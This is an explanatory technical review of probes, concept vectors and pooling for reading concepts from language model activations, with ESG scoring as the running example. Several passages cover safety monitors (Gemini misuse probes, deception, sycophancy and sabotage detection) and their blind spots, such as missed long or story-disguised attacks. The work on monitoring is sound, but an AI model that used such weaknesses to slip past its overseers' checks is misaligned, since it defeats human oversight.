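# Reading concept presence from language model activations: probes, concept vectors and self-report

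## What is being read when a concept is read from activations?

A large language model turns its input text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a word. Researchers use these numbers to score texts for concepts. For example, they score whether a user's message asks for help with a cyberattack, or whether a sentence in an annual report deals with the environment. To do this, they record the model's activations for texts that people have already labelled, and look for a pattern that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. They then use this pattern to score new texts.

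Google already uses the technique in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that read the activations of Gemini models to catch requests for offensive hacking. In finance, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) scored sentences from company reports and news articles for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content.

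### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step lets a token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step (a small network, written MLP below) then processes each vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in:

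$$u^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = u^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}(u^{(\ell)})$$

An activation is the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ that layer $\ell$ holds for one token. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

These models are causal, so a token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones. If a sentence opens with "The green", the activation at "green" is the same whether the text goes on to discuss traffic lights or climate policy. Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text.

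Training gives a reason to expect that it does. The model learns by predicting the next token, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that each token's final vector should therefore hold rich information about everything up to that token, even though any single prediction needs only a little of it. The last position also has a special job. As Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, explain, its activation is the only state from which the model can produce its next token. That is why researchers often place the passage inside a fixed prompt, or wrapper, that ends with a question about the concept. The next token is then the start of an answer, and the last activation has to carry whatever the answer needs. (The alternative is to combine the activations of all the tokens, which goes by the name of pooling.)

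In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) show when the last token's vector starts to summarize a passage. They trained simple classifiers on this vector to detect four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) in short passages, with a separate classifier for every layer of Llama-3-8B. Before the first layer, where the vector reflects only the last token, accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. After the first layer and every later one, accuracy was well above 50%.

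The model stays frozen throughout, so its weights keep their released values and only the small classifier on top is trained. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, changes the model's weights to suit the task. When a frozen model is going to process the text anyway, the classifier can use the activations it already produces, which adds little computation. Kramár and colleagues roughly matched the accuracy of prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. A researcher with an archive of annual reports doesn't get that saving, because they first have to run the model over the archive.

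### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept such as "environment" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, rather than to one of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for research on the inner workings of neural networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

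In its additive form the hypothesis treats an activation as a sum:

$$h = b + x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $x_i$ is how strongly that concept is active, and $b$ is a constant. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) names two properties that make such a representation linear. The first is composition as addition, which means that when two concepts are active together, their contributions add up. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that a more strongly active concept has a longer vector in the same direction.

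If that holds, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can measure a concept. Take a list of weights $w$ and compute

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot b + x_1 (w \cdot W_1) + x_2 (w \cdot W_2) + \dots$$

If $w \cdot W_1 = 1$ and every other product is zero, the score equals $x_1$ plus a constant, so it indicates both whether concept 1 is active and how strongly. If another product isn't zero, such as the one for "finance", then financial language also changes the environment score. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, this interference must affect the scores for at least some of them.

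How much of this is true? Lee and colleagues think the question is badly posed. The strong version, on which every concept is a direction, already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, on which some concepts are directions, can never fail, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept wasn't one of the "some". They propose fixing a model, a layer, a concept and a set of texts $\mathcal{D}$, and then asking whether any linear function of the activation predicts the label $y(x)$ with an average error below a stated tolerance:

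$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

A success supports the claim only for that combination. For example, vector arithmetic on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of one set of analogy puzzles but under 30% of a larger set.

Passing this test shows only that a simple reader can recover the concept. Showing that the model uses the concept to produce its output takes an experiment that changes the activation and measures the effect. Passing the test also doesn't identify the concept's own direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the arrow that separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and the weights that read the concept off. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, so they are easy to confuse, but they change differently when the activations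 are rescaled. In a two-dimensional example, if the first coordinate of every activation is doubled, an arrow (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. An accurate set of weights may therefore point in a different direction from the concept's arrow.

Even if a score is perfectly linear, its size may not show how much of a concept is present. In an example from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the log-odds that a model's output will be in French are a linear function of its internal representation of the input, so each equal step along the French direction multiplies the odds by the same factor. The score measures how probable French output is, and a text with a higher score doesn't necessarily contain more French.

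### Four quantities that one score can stand for

ESG research has a standing problem with the word "green". A quarter of the sentences in the dataset that Hazenoot and colleagues used came from keyword searches, and they note that a sentence with "green" in it could be about a traffic light. Consider an invented line from a contractor's annual report:

> The city paid us $2 million to replace the green lamps in its traffic lights, and the new lamps use half the electricity.

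Whether the text contains environmental content depends on the annotators' rule. Saving electricity probably counts, so the label is probably yes, even though "green" here describes only the colour of a lamp. Experts also differ on such cases. All three annotators of the ESG dataset agreed on 89.8% of sentences for the environmental label and on 87.0% for governance.

How much of the text concerns the environment is a separate question. About half of its clauses do, but the share is smaller if we judge by what the sentence is mainly about, since it reports a contract. Anthropic faced this problem when it had its Claude models rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept was to a text. The instructions told the model to weigh both how often the text mentions the concept and how central it is. In the lamp example, the first criterion supports a higher rating than the second.

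A score can also measure the classifier's confidence. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels might give the sentence 0.97, which estimates the chance that annotators would say yes, not the share of the sentence that is environmental. A whole page on an obscure emissions rule might get 0.6 because the training texts contained nothing like it. Hazenoot and colleagues read their concept-vector score both as how active a concept is in a sentence and as how confident the model is, and one of their errors shows why the two readings need to be separated. A company described its business as economically, socially and environmentally conscious. The sentence scored high among the environmental positives, but the annotators had labelled it negative. It has little environmental content, just one adverb out of three, but the model's confidence may still be high. The label may also be wrong, as Hazenoot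 and colleagues acknowledge, and we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

Finally, the score does not measure the model's own state. Abdelwahab and colleagues describe the concepts they detect as what "we might say a model is 'thinking' about", and they plot an ambition score that rises and falls word by word through a story. But their labels describe texts, because another language model judged each training example from its wording. The plot is good evidence that the activations register ambition where the story turns to it, but no evidence that the model has ambitions. Similarly, activations can register the electricity saving in the contractor's sentence without the model favouring it or writing anything different because of it.

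### Where the score comes from

Five kinds of score for the lamp sentence will come up repeatedly:

- A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.
- A concept vector is a direction in one layer's activation space, and the score measures how far the sentence's activation points along it.
- An embedding baseline sends the sentence to a separate model, built to turn texts into vectors, and trains a classifier on those vectors.
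- Word counts use only the words on the page, for instance the share of them that appear on a list of environmental terms (if "green" is on the list, the lamps count).
- The model's own answer is its reply when someone asks whether the sentence has environmental content, and Hazenoot and colleagues turned the reply into a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

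### Accuracy, F1, AUC and the threshold

A score becomes a decision only when someone picks a threshold and treats every text above it as a yes. Suppose a method scores ten sentences, of which five are environmental:

| Sentences | Scores |
|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Other | 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the method marks the concept as present in all ten cases, and its accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases accuracy to 100% without changing the scores.

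AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive sentence scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The table has 25 such pairs, and the environmental sentence scores higher in all of them, so the AUC is 1.0. Random scores would give about 0.5.

F1 does need a threshold. It combines precision, the share of yes decisions that are correct, with recall, the share of true positives that the method finds:

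$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. At 0.97, the method labels every example negative, and accuracy is still 50% but F1 drops to zero.

F1 is useful when positives are rare, because a classifier can then be accurate while missing most of them. In the governance data, only 538 of 2,000 sentences are positive, so a program that labelled every sentence negative would be 73.1% accurate. Hazenoot and colleagues' word-list classifier was 74.1% accurate but found only 7% of the governance sentences, and its F1 was 0.128.

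Something close to the ten-sentence case happens in practice. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. It answered yes every time, for an accuracy of 50%. The logit margin, which is the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no", still had an AUC of 0.89. Correcting a single number, in effect the threshold, raised accuracy to 81%. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the original 50% would have suggested that the probe had found hidden knowledge, when much of the difference came from the model's threshold.

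AUC is also limited because it measures only how well a score ranks examples, and a monitoring system needs a cutoff. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on separate validation data, counting false alarms on harmless requests most heavily. A cutoff chosen this way can perform poorly on new data. For one concept-vector score on governance, Hazenoot and colleagues got an F1 of 0.659 when they picked the best threshold on the test sentences, and 0.407 when they used the threshold from validation data. Accuracy fell only from 0.828 to 0.802, and AUC didn't change because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

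### Why activations add no information about the text

The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so they can't contain anything about the text that the text lacks. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. For a concept label $C$, a text $T$ and its activations $h(T)$,

$$I(C;\, h(T)) \le I(C;\, T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The two sides are equal if no two texts share the same activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) drew the uncomfortable conclusion that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. On that measure there is nothing for a probe to discover. What needs a definition, it argued, is ease of extraction.

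A linear probe can miss a concept that could be worked out from the activations. In a 2023 experiment recounted by Lee and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues probed a model that had learned to predict moves in Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from who owns it and whose turn it is, so a probe that could combine the two would also have recovered the colour. A linear probe can't do this because it computes a weighted sum, and the current player's stones are black on one turn and white on the next.

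*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) counts only the information that a reader with limited data can learn. Under that definition, processing a text can add information. A probe can therefore beat a classifier that sees only words, because the model's layers have already done processing that the classifier would have to learn from a few thousand labels. The model computes its own answer from the activations, so the answer can hold less information than they do.

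## How does a linear probe turn activations into a score?

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation $h$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

A higher score means the concept is more likely to be present. The formula does not specify how to find good weights or which activation should represent the text. A text has one activation for every token in every layer.

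### From labelled texts to a table of numbers

The procedure starts with texts that people have labelled. Hazenoot and colleagues had 2,000 sentences for each ESG topic. They placed each sentence in a wrapper, such as one that opens with "Does the following sentence contain ESG Environmental content?" and ends by asking for a yes or no. They then ran the model over the wrapped text and stored its activations, which doesn't require the model to write a reply. Keeping only the last token's activation from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B gives a table with 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels.

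Sometimes a probe must be restricted to certain tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on pairs of dialogues that differ only in the opening instruction, which calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. With activations from the instruction, the probe could tell the dialogues apart just by detecting the word "deceptive". They therefore gave it only the activations from the assistant's words, which make up 7 of the 56 tokens in their example. These words are the same in both dialogues, but their activations differ because each activation depends on the preceding tokens.

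The next step is to standardise the columns, because some numbers in an activation vary far more than others. For column $j$, with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $d_j$ over the training texts,

$$x_j = \frac{h_j - m_j}{d_j}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the training texts alone, so that no information about the test texts leaks into training. Standardising doesn't complicate the final score, since a weight $w_j$ on $x_j$ is the same as a weight $w_j/d_j$ on the original number, with a different constant. Most fitting methods penalise large weights, so without standardising, a column measured on a small scale would need a large weight and be penalised more.

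### Three ways to find the weights

**Difference in means.** Average the activations of the texts with the concept, average those of the texts without it, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Taking the difference between the class means needs no tuning. It gives the best direction if the activations within each class scatter equally in all directions around their mean, but it doesn't account for scatter that is larger in some directions than in others.

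**Ridge regression.** Code the labels $y_i$ as +1 and −1, and choose the weights that predict them with the smallest squared error, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here the label is a number to hit, so a positive text that scores 3 counts as an error of 2, even though it is on the correct side. With two classes, the solution always points in the direction

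$$w \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0), \qquad \lambda = \alpha / n$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among texts of the same class and which numbers vary together. With no penalty, this is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both classes follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, no other score separates them with a higher AUC. With a very large penalty, $\Sigma_W$ stops mattering and the direction becomes the difference in means.

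**Logistic regression.** Model the probability of a positive label, and choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable, again with a penalty:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad \min_{w,b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the label increase linearly with the score. The activations don't have to be normally distributed, but if they are, and both classes have the same covariance, an unpenalised fit with enough data gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant. Texts far on the correct side of the boundary add almost nothing to the training loss, so the weights depend mostly on texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

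### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Texts without the concept average (0, 0) and texts with it average (2, 0). Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. For instance, $x_1$ might respond to both environmental content and formal style, while $x_2$ responds only to formal style.

The difference in means is (2, 0), so this probe's score depends only on $x_1$. The standard deviation is 1, so the class means are 2 standard deviations apart. For normal distributions the AUC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.92, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

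Fisher's direction is

$$\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the direction matters for ranking, so we can use the simpler score $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$. The class averages are still 2 apart, but the variance is now $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$ and the standard deviation is 0.6. The separation increases to 3.33 standard deviations and the AUC to about 0.99.

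A formal legal notice with no environmental content might be at (1.6, 2). The difference in means marks it as environmental because $x_1 = 1.6$ is above the cutoff of 1, halfway between the averages. The other score is $1.6 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0$, the average for texts without the concept.

The concept's arrow, the direction in which the concept shifts the activations, is (2, 0), but the weights that separate the classes best point 39 degrees away from it. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about the concept. It gets a large weight because it predicts the noise in $x_1$. A large weight is therefore no evidence that the concept affects the number that the weight multiplies. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers the arrow, which here turns (5.56, −4.44) back into (2, 0).

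The gain also depends on the noise staying the same. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated in a new set of texts, the score $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ would have a standard deviation of 1.28 and a separation of only 1.56. The difference in means would still have a separation of 2, making it the better probe.

### The same effect in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured the gap in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ for penalties $\lambda$ ranging from almost zero to the limit where the direction is just the difference in means, and tested each direction on new texts. The tasks were telling true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and telling positive from negative restaurant and shop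 reviews. The best directions had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means.

They also used the directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change its output, and the ranking reversed. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, a direction close to the best probe had only 22 to 54% of the effect when probing and steering used the same text. The best probe had seemed to steer just as well in an earlier test, but that test used full reviews for probing and shortened ones for steering. How well a direction works as a probe is therefore a poor guide to its effect in steering.

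The difference in means is sometimes better at detection too, outside the training distribution. Bajwa and Poesio compared it with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using test sets that differ from the training data. Logistic regression was better at recognising high-stakes conversations, with an AUC of 0.774 against 0.737. The difference in means was better at detecting deception when both probes read only the last token, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.571. We would expect the deception result if logistic regression had learned to cancel noise that took a different form in the new texts, though they didn't test this explanation.

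### Why probes need regularisation

The two-dimensional example took the covariance as known, but training a real probe requires estimating it, usually from fewer texts than an activation has numbers. The matrix $\Sigma_W$ then has no inverse, so Fisher's formula can't be applied without a penalty. Logistic regression also needs a penalty. With 4,096 weights and 1,000 sentences, some set of weights will almost always separate the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Doubling those weights lowers the training loss further, so without a penalty the weights grow forever.

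Adding $\lambda I$ solves both problems but reduces the separation. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ changes the direction from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4) and lowers the separation from 3.33 to 2.77. When the covariance is an estimate, some of this loss is worth accepting, because many of the patterns the probe would otherwise use are due to chance. Sadeghi and Becker found the best probes near the point where $\lambda$ equals the average variance of a number within a class, which is 1 in the example. Hazenoot and colleagues used $\alpha = 200$ on standardised activations, which with 1,600 training sentences works out at $\lambda = 0.125$, or about an eighth of a number's variance.

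*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ordinary logistic regression performs when only the penalty strength, $\lambda$, is tuned. For each layer, the method trains a probe at several values of $\lambda$, keeps the value with the best accuracy on validation texts, and refits on the training and validation texts together. The paper compares it with two more elaborate methods on seven models and six datasets. xRFM trains a nonlinear predictor and extracts directions from it, and Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS) estimates a distribution over directions. Average accuracy at the best layer was 87.4% for RAPTOR, 87.1% for xRFM and 85.4% for GCS. RAPTOR matched or beat xRFM in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, so the two had similar accuracy, but RAPTOR was faster to train.

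The methods differed more clearly in stability. Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the labelled texts, retrained, and repeated this 20 times. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average over layers was 0.87 to 0.98 for RAPTOR, 0.73 to 0.83 for xRFM and 0.93 to 0.99 for GCS. These values overstate the stability of every method, because any two runs share about 80% of their texts. GCS was the most stable of the three but the least accurate, so stability alone doesn't show that a direction is right.

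Their mathematical model explains what the penalty does. Write the fitted direction as a part along the true weights, of length $a$, and a random part at right angles to it, of length $\sigma$. Then

$$\cos(\text{fitted}, \text{true}) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \cos(\text{run 1}, \text{run 2}) \approx \frac{a^2}{a^2+\sigma^2}$$

The second formula assumes that the two runs use separate texts, so their random parts are independent. If two such runs had a similarity of 0.81 to each other, each would have a similarity of 0.9 to the true weights. A good penalty shrinks $\sigma$ relative to $a$, which improves both accuracy and stability.

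### How few positive examples are enough?

Often, positive examples are scarce but negative ones are plentiful. A company that monitors its model for sabotage may have millions of harmless transcripts and three that show sabotage. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negatives help. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They compared training sets of 1 to 10 positives and equally many negatives with sets that had the same positives but 1,750 negatives for spam, or 340 for dishonesty.

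With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, averaged over the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

A simple calculation shows why we might expect this. If a number has variance $v$ within each class, the estimated gap between the class averages has an error variance of

$$v\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)$$

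With 5 positives and 5 negatives this is $0.4\,v$, and with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives it is $0.2\,v$. So the extra negatives halve the error, but after that the few positives are the limit. (The negatives also help to estimate the covariance.)

Tyagi and Heimersheim then asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised the AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real emails would have. Performance fell when the generated emails brought the total to ten or twenty times the original number, probably because the probes started to learn the style of the generated emails. Larger models in the Qwen-3 family tended to need fewer positive examples, though not at every step up in size.

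The title overstates these results. Spam is an easy concept, and on text messages rather than emails, the extra negatives raised the AUC by just 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. More importantly, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails the model classified correctly when asked and questions it answered correctly when not pressed to lie. The results therefore don't apply to cases where the model is wrong or unsure, where a monitor may well be most useful.

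### From many tokens to one score

So far the last token has stood for the whole text. The two other standard choices are mean pooling, which averages over all tokens, and max pooling, which takes the largest value:

$$s_{\text{last}} = w \cdot h_T + b, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_t \; w \cdot h_t + b$$

Averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. The order does matter for the maximum, although researchers call both versions "max pooling". Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and both weights are 1. Each token scores 3, so the highest score is 3. But if we first take the maximum of each coordinate, we get (3, 3), which scores 6 even though neither token has that activation.

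The best pooling method depends on where the evidence is in the text. In one example from Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or names the right country. The two replies are identical up to the last word. The best probe on new data used only the last token (AUC 0.879), and the mean-pooled probes did worst because they averaged one informative word with a dozen uninformative ones. In high-stakes conversations, the evidence is spread over many sentences, and the two last-token probes scored lower (about 0.69) than probes that used the whole text (0.74 to 0.77).

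Sadeghi and Becker's tests fit this pattern. Mean pooling scored 0.007 to 0.016 AUC lower than the last token on truthfulness and 0.006 to 0.015 higher on reviews, although the gains weren't statistically significant. Max pooling scored 0.04 to 0.10 lower in every test. However, they applied weights trained on last tokens to every token, so the result shows that such weights don't carry over, not that max pooling is bad in general. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a probe for each kind of pooling on ESG data, and found that the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

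### Learning where to look

An attention probe learns the pooling from the labels. It has two lists of weights, a query $q$ that determines how much each token counts and a vector $v$ that scores it:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \,(v \cdot h_t) + b, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

The shares $a_t$ add up to 1. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same share and the probe is a mean-pooled linear probe. *ReLope* (2026) starts training close to that point, so training moves the probe away from the average only where that improves its fit to the labels. The query adds one weight per number in the activation. But since the shares depend on the activations, the probe is no longer strictly linear.

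An attention probe can be much more accurate than a linear probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict how DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, will finally answer a multiple-choice question. An attention probe was right 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, no better than chance, so the extra flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the result. The activations seem to encode the coming answer at particular tokens, which a probe has to find.

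Learned pooling can also make a probe worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its angles to 600 reference activations. Its attention probes for unsafe replies did consistently worse than a mean-pooled linear probe. Giving the rarer class more weight in training helped a lot and a stronger penalty helped a little, but neither closed the gap. An attention probe has to learn both how to weight the tokens and how to score them from the same labels, and for some datasets a plain average is good enough.

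*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a more elaborate option, covariance pooling. It scores how the numbers in the activations rise and fall together over the course of a text, which an average doesn't capture.

### Probes for very long prompts

The method of pooling token scores matters most when a text is long. Imagine a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which 10 tokens belong to a request for malware and score +10 each, while the other 990 score −1. A mean-pooled probe would miss the request because the average is −0.89, while taking the maximum, 10, would catch it. But taking the maximum makes false positives more likely as texts get longer. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring that high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false positive about 59% of the time.

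Kramár and colleagues faced exactly this problem with Gemini, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They started from attention probes with several queries and vectors side by side, called heads, and first passed each activation through a small neural network. They then changed how the probe combines the tokens:

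- The MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results.
- The rolling-means probe computes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest window. A single odd token can't set it off so easily, and a short attack doesn't disappear in the average of the whole prompt.
- AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, searched for further designs automatically.

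| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The last column combines nine test sets and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the attention probe can miss almost nine in ten long attacks and still have a lower error than MultiMax. The rolling-means probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, comes close to the probe trained on long contexts and takes a fraction of the compute to train.

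Each probe design was trained 100 times from different random starting points, and the run with the lowest validation error was kept. Selecting the best run lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as a classifier. The two can be combined in a cascade, where the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either one alone, although the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

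### Combining layers

The researcher must also choose which layer the probe reads. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths and found that early layers were clearly worse. One eighth of the way through the model, the AUC for truthfulness was 0.82 to 0.89. From three eighths onwards, it changed by no more than 0.04. Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. A middle layer is therefore a reasonable default, but the best layer differs between concepts.

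We can avoid choosing a single layer by using many. One design in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, fits a separate logistic probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Hazenoot and colleagues used all layers except the earliest, which leaves 31 in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one ridge classifier per layer, so every sentence got 31 scores, and then trained a logistic regression to weight these scores and combine them into a final one. This two-stage method is called stacking.

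A ridge classifier with thousands of weights fits its training sentences almost perfectly. If the second-stage logistic regression learned from the scores on those same sentences, all 31 predictors would look nearly perfect, and it would give the most weight to the layers that had memorised the most, which might be the worst on new sentences.

The remedy is to give the logistic regression only out-of-fold scores, meaning scores from classifiers that have never seen the sentence in question. With 2,000 sentences it works like this:

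1. Set aside 400 sentences for testing, which leaves 1,600.
2. Divide the 1,600 into five groups of 320. For each layer, train a ridge classifier on four groups and score the fifth. After five rounds, every sentence has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.
3. Fit the logistic regression on these scores, 31 per sentence.
4. Retrain each layer's ridge classifier on all 1,600 sentences, score the 400 test sentences, and combine their scores with the logistic regression from step 3.
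5. Repeat everything with a different 400 set aside, until each sentence has been in the test set once.

This is nested cross-validation. The inner loop, in step 2, stops the second stage from learning from memorised labels. The outer loop keeps the test sentences out of both stages. Hazenoot and colleagues also recomputed the means and standard deviations used for standardisation inside every loop. For Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure trains 930 ridge classifiers per topic, which is feasible because each has a closed-form solution.

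Hazenoot and colleagues advise against using the second-stage weights to infer where in the model the concept is. The scores from different layers are so similar that the logistic regression can shift weight between layers with little effect on its predictions, and the weights changed considerably from fold to fold. To find out which layers carry a concept, we would have to test each layer separately.

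Nested cross-validation also can't remove bias from choices made outside its loops. Hazenoot and colleagues picked the probe's wrapper partly by comparing accuracies on the same 2,000 sentences, so they describe the resulting figures as somewhat optimistic.

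## How do concept activation vectors and recursive feature machines find a direction?

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. Scaled to length 1, this direction can serve as a concept vector $v$, and a text's score is the projection $v \cdot h$ of its activation $h$ onto $v$. Concept activation vectors take their direction from a linear classifier. Recursive feature machines fit a nonlinear predictor and then find the directions that its predictions depend on.

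### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wanted to measure, for example, how much a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes, even if nobody had trained the network to label stripes.

The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's boundary consists of the points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$. Moving along the boundary leaves the score unchanged, so the weights $w$ must be at right angles to it. The CAV is this perpendicular, pointing towards the concept examples:

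$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A CAV is therefore a linear probe that uses random examples as negatives. It can work with little data. With 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" output than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier visualisation, in which a picture generated to activate the network's dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

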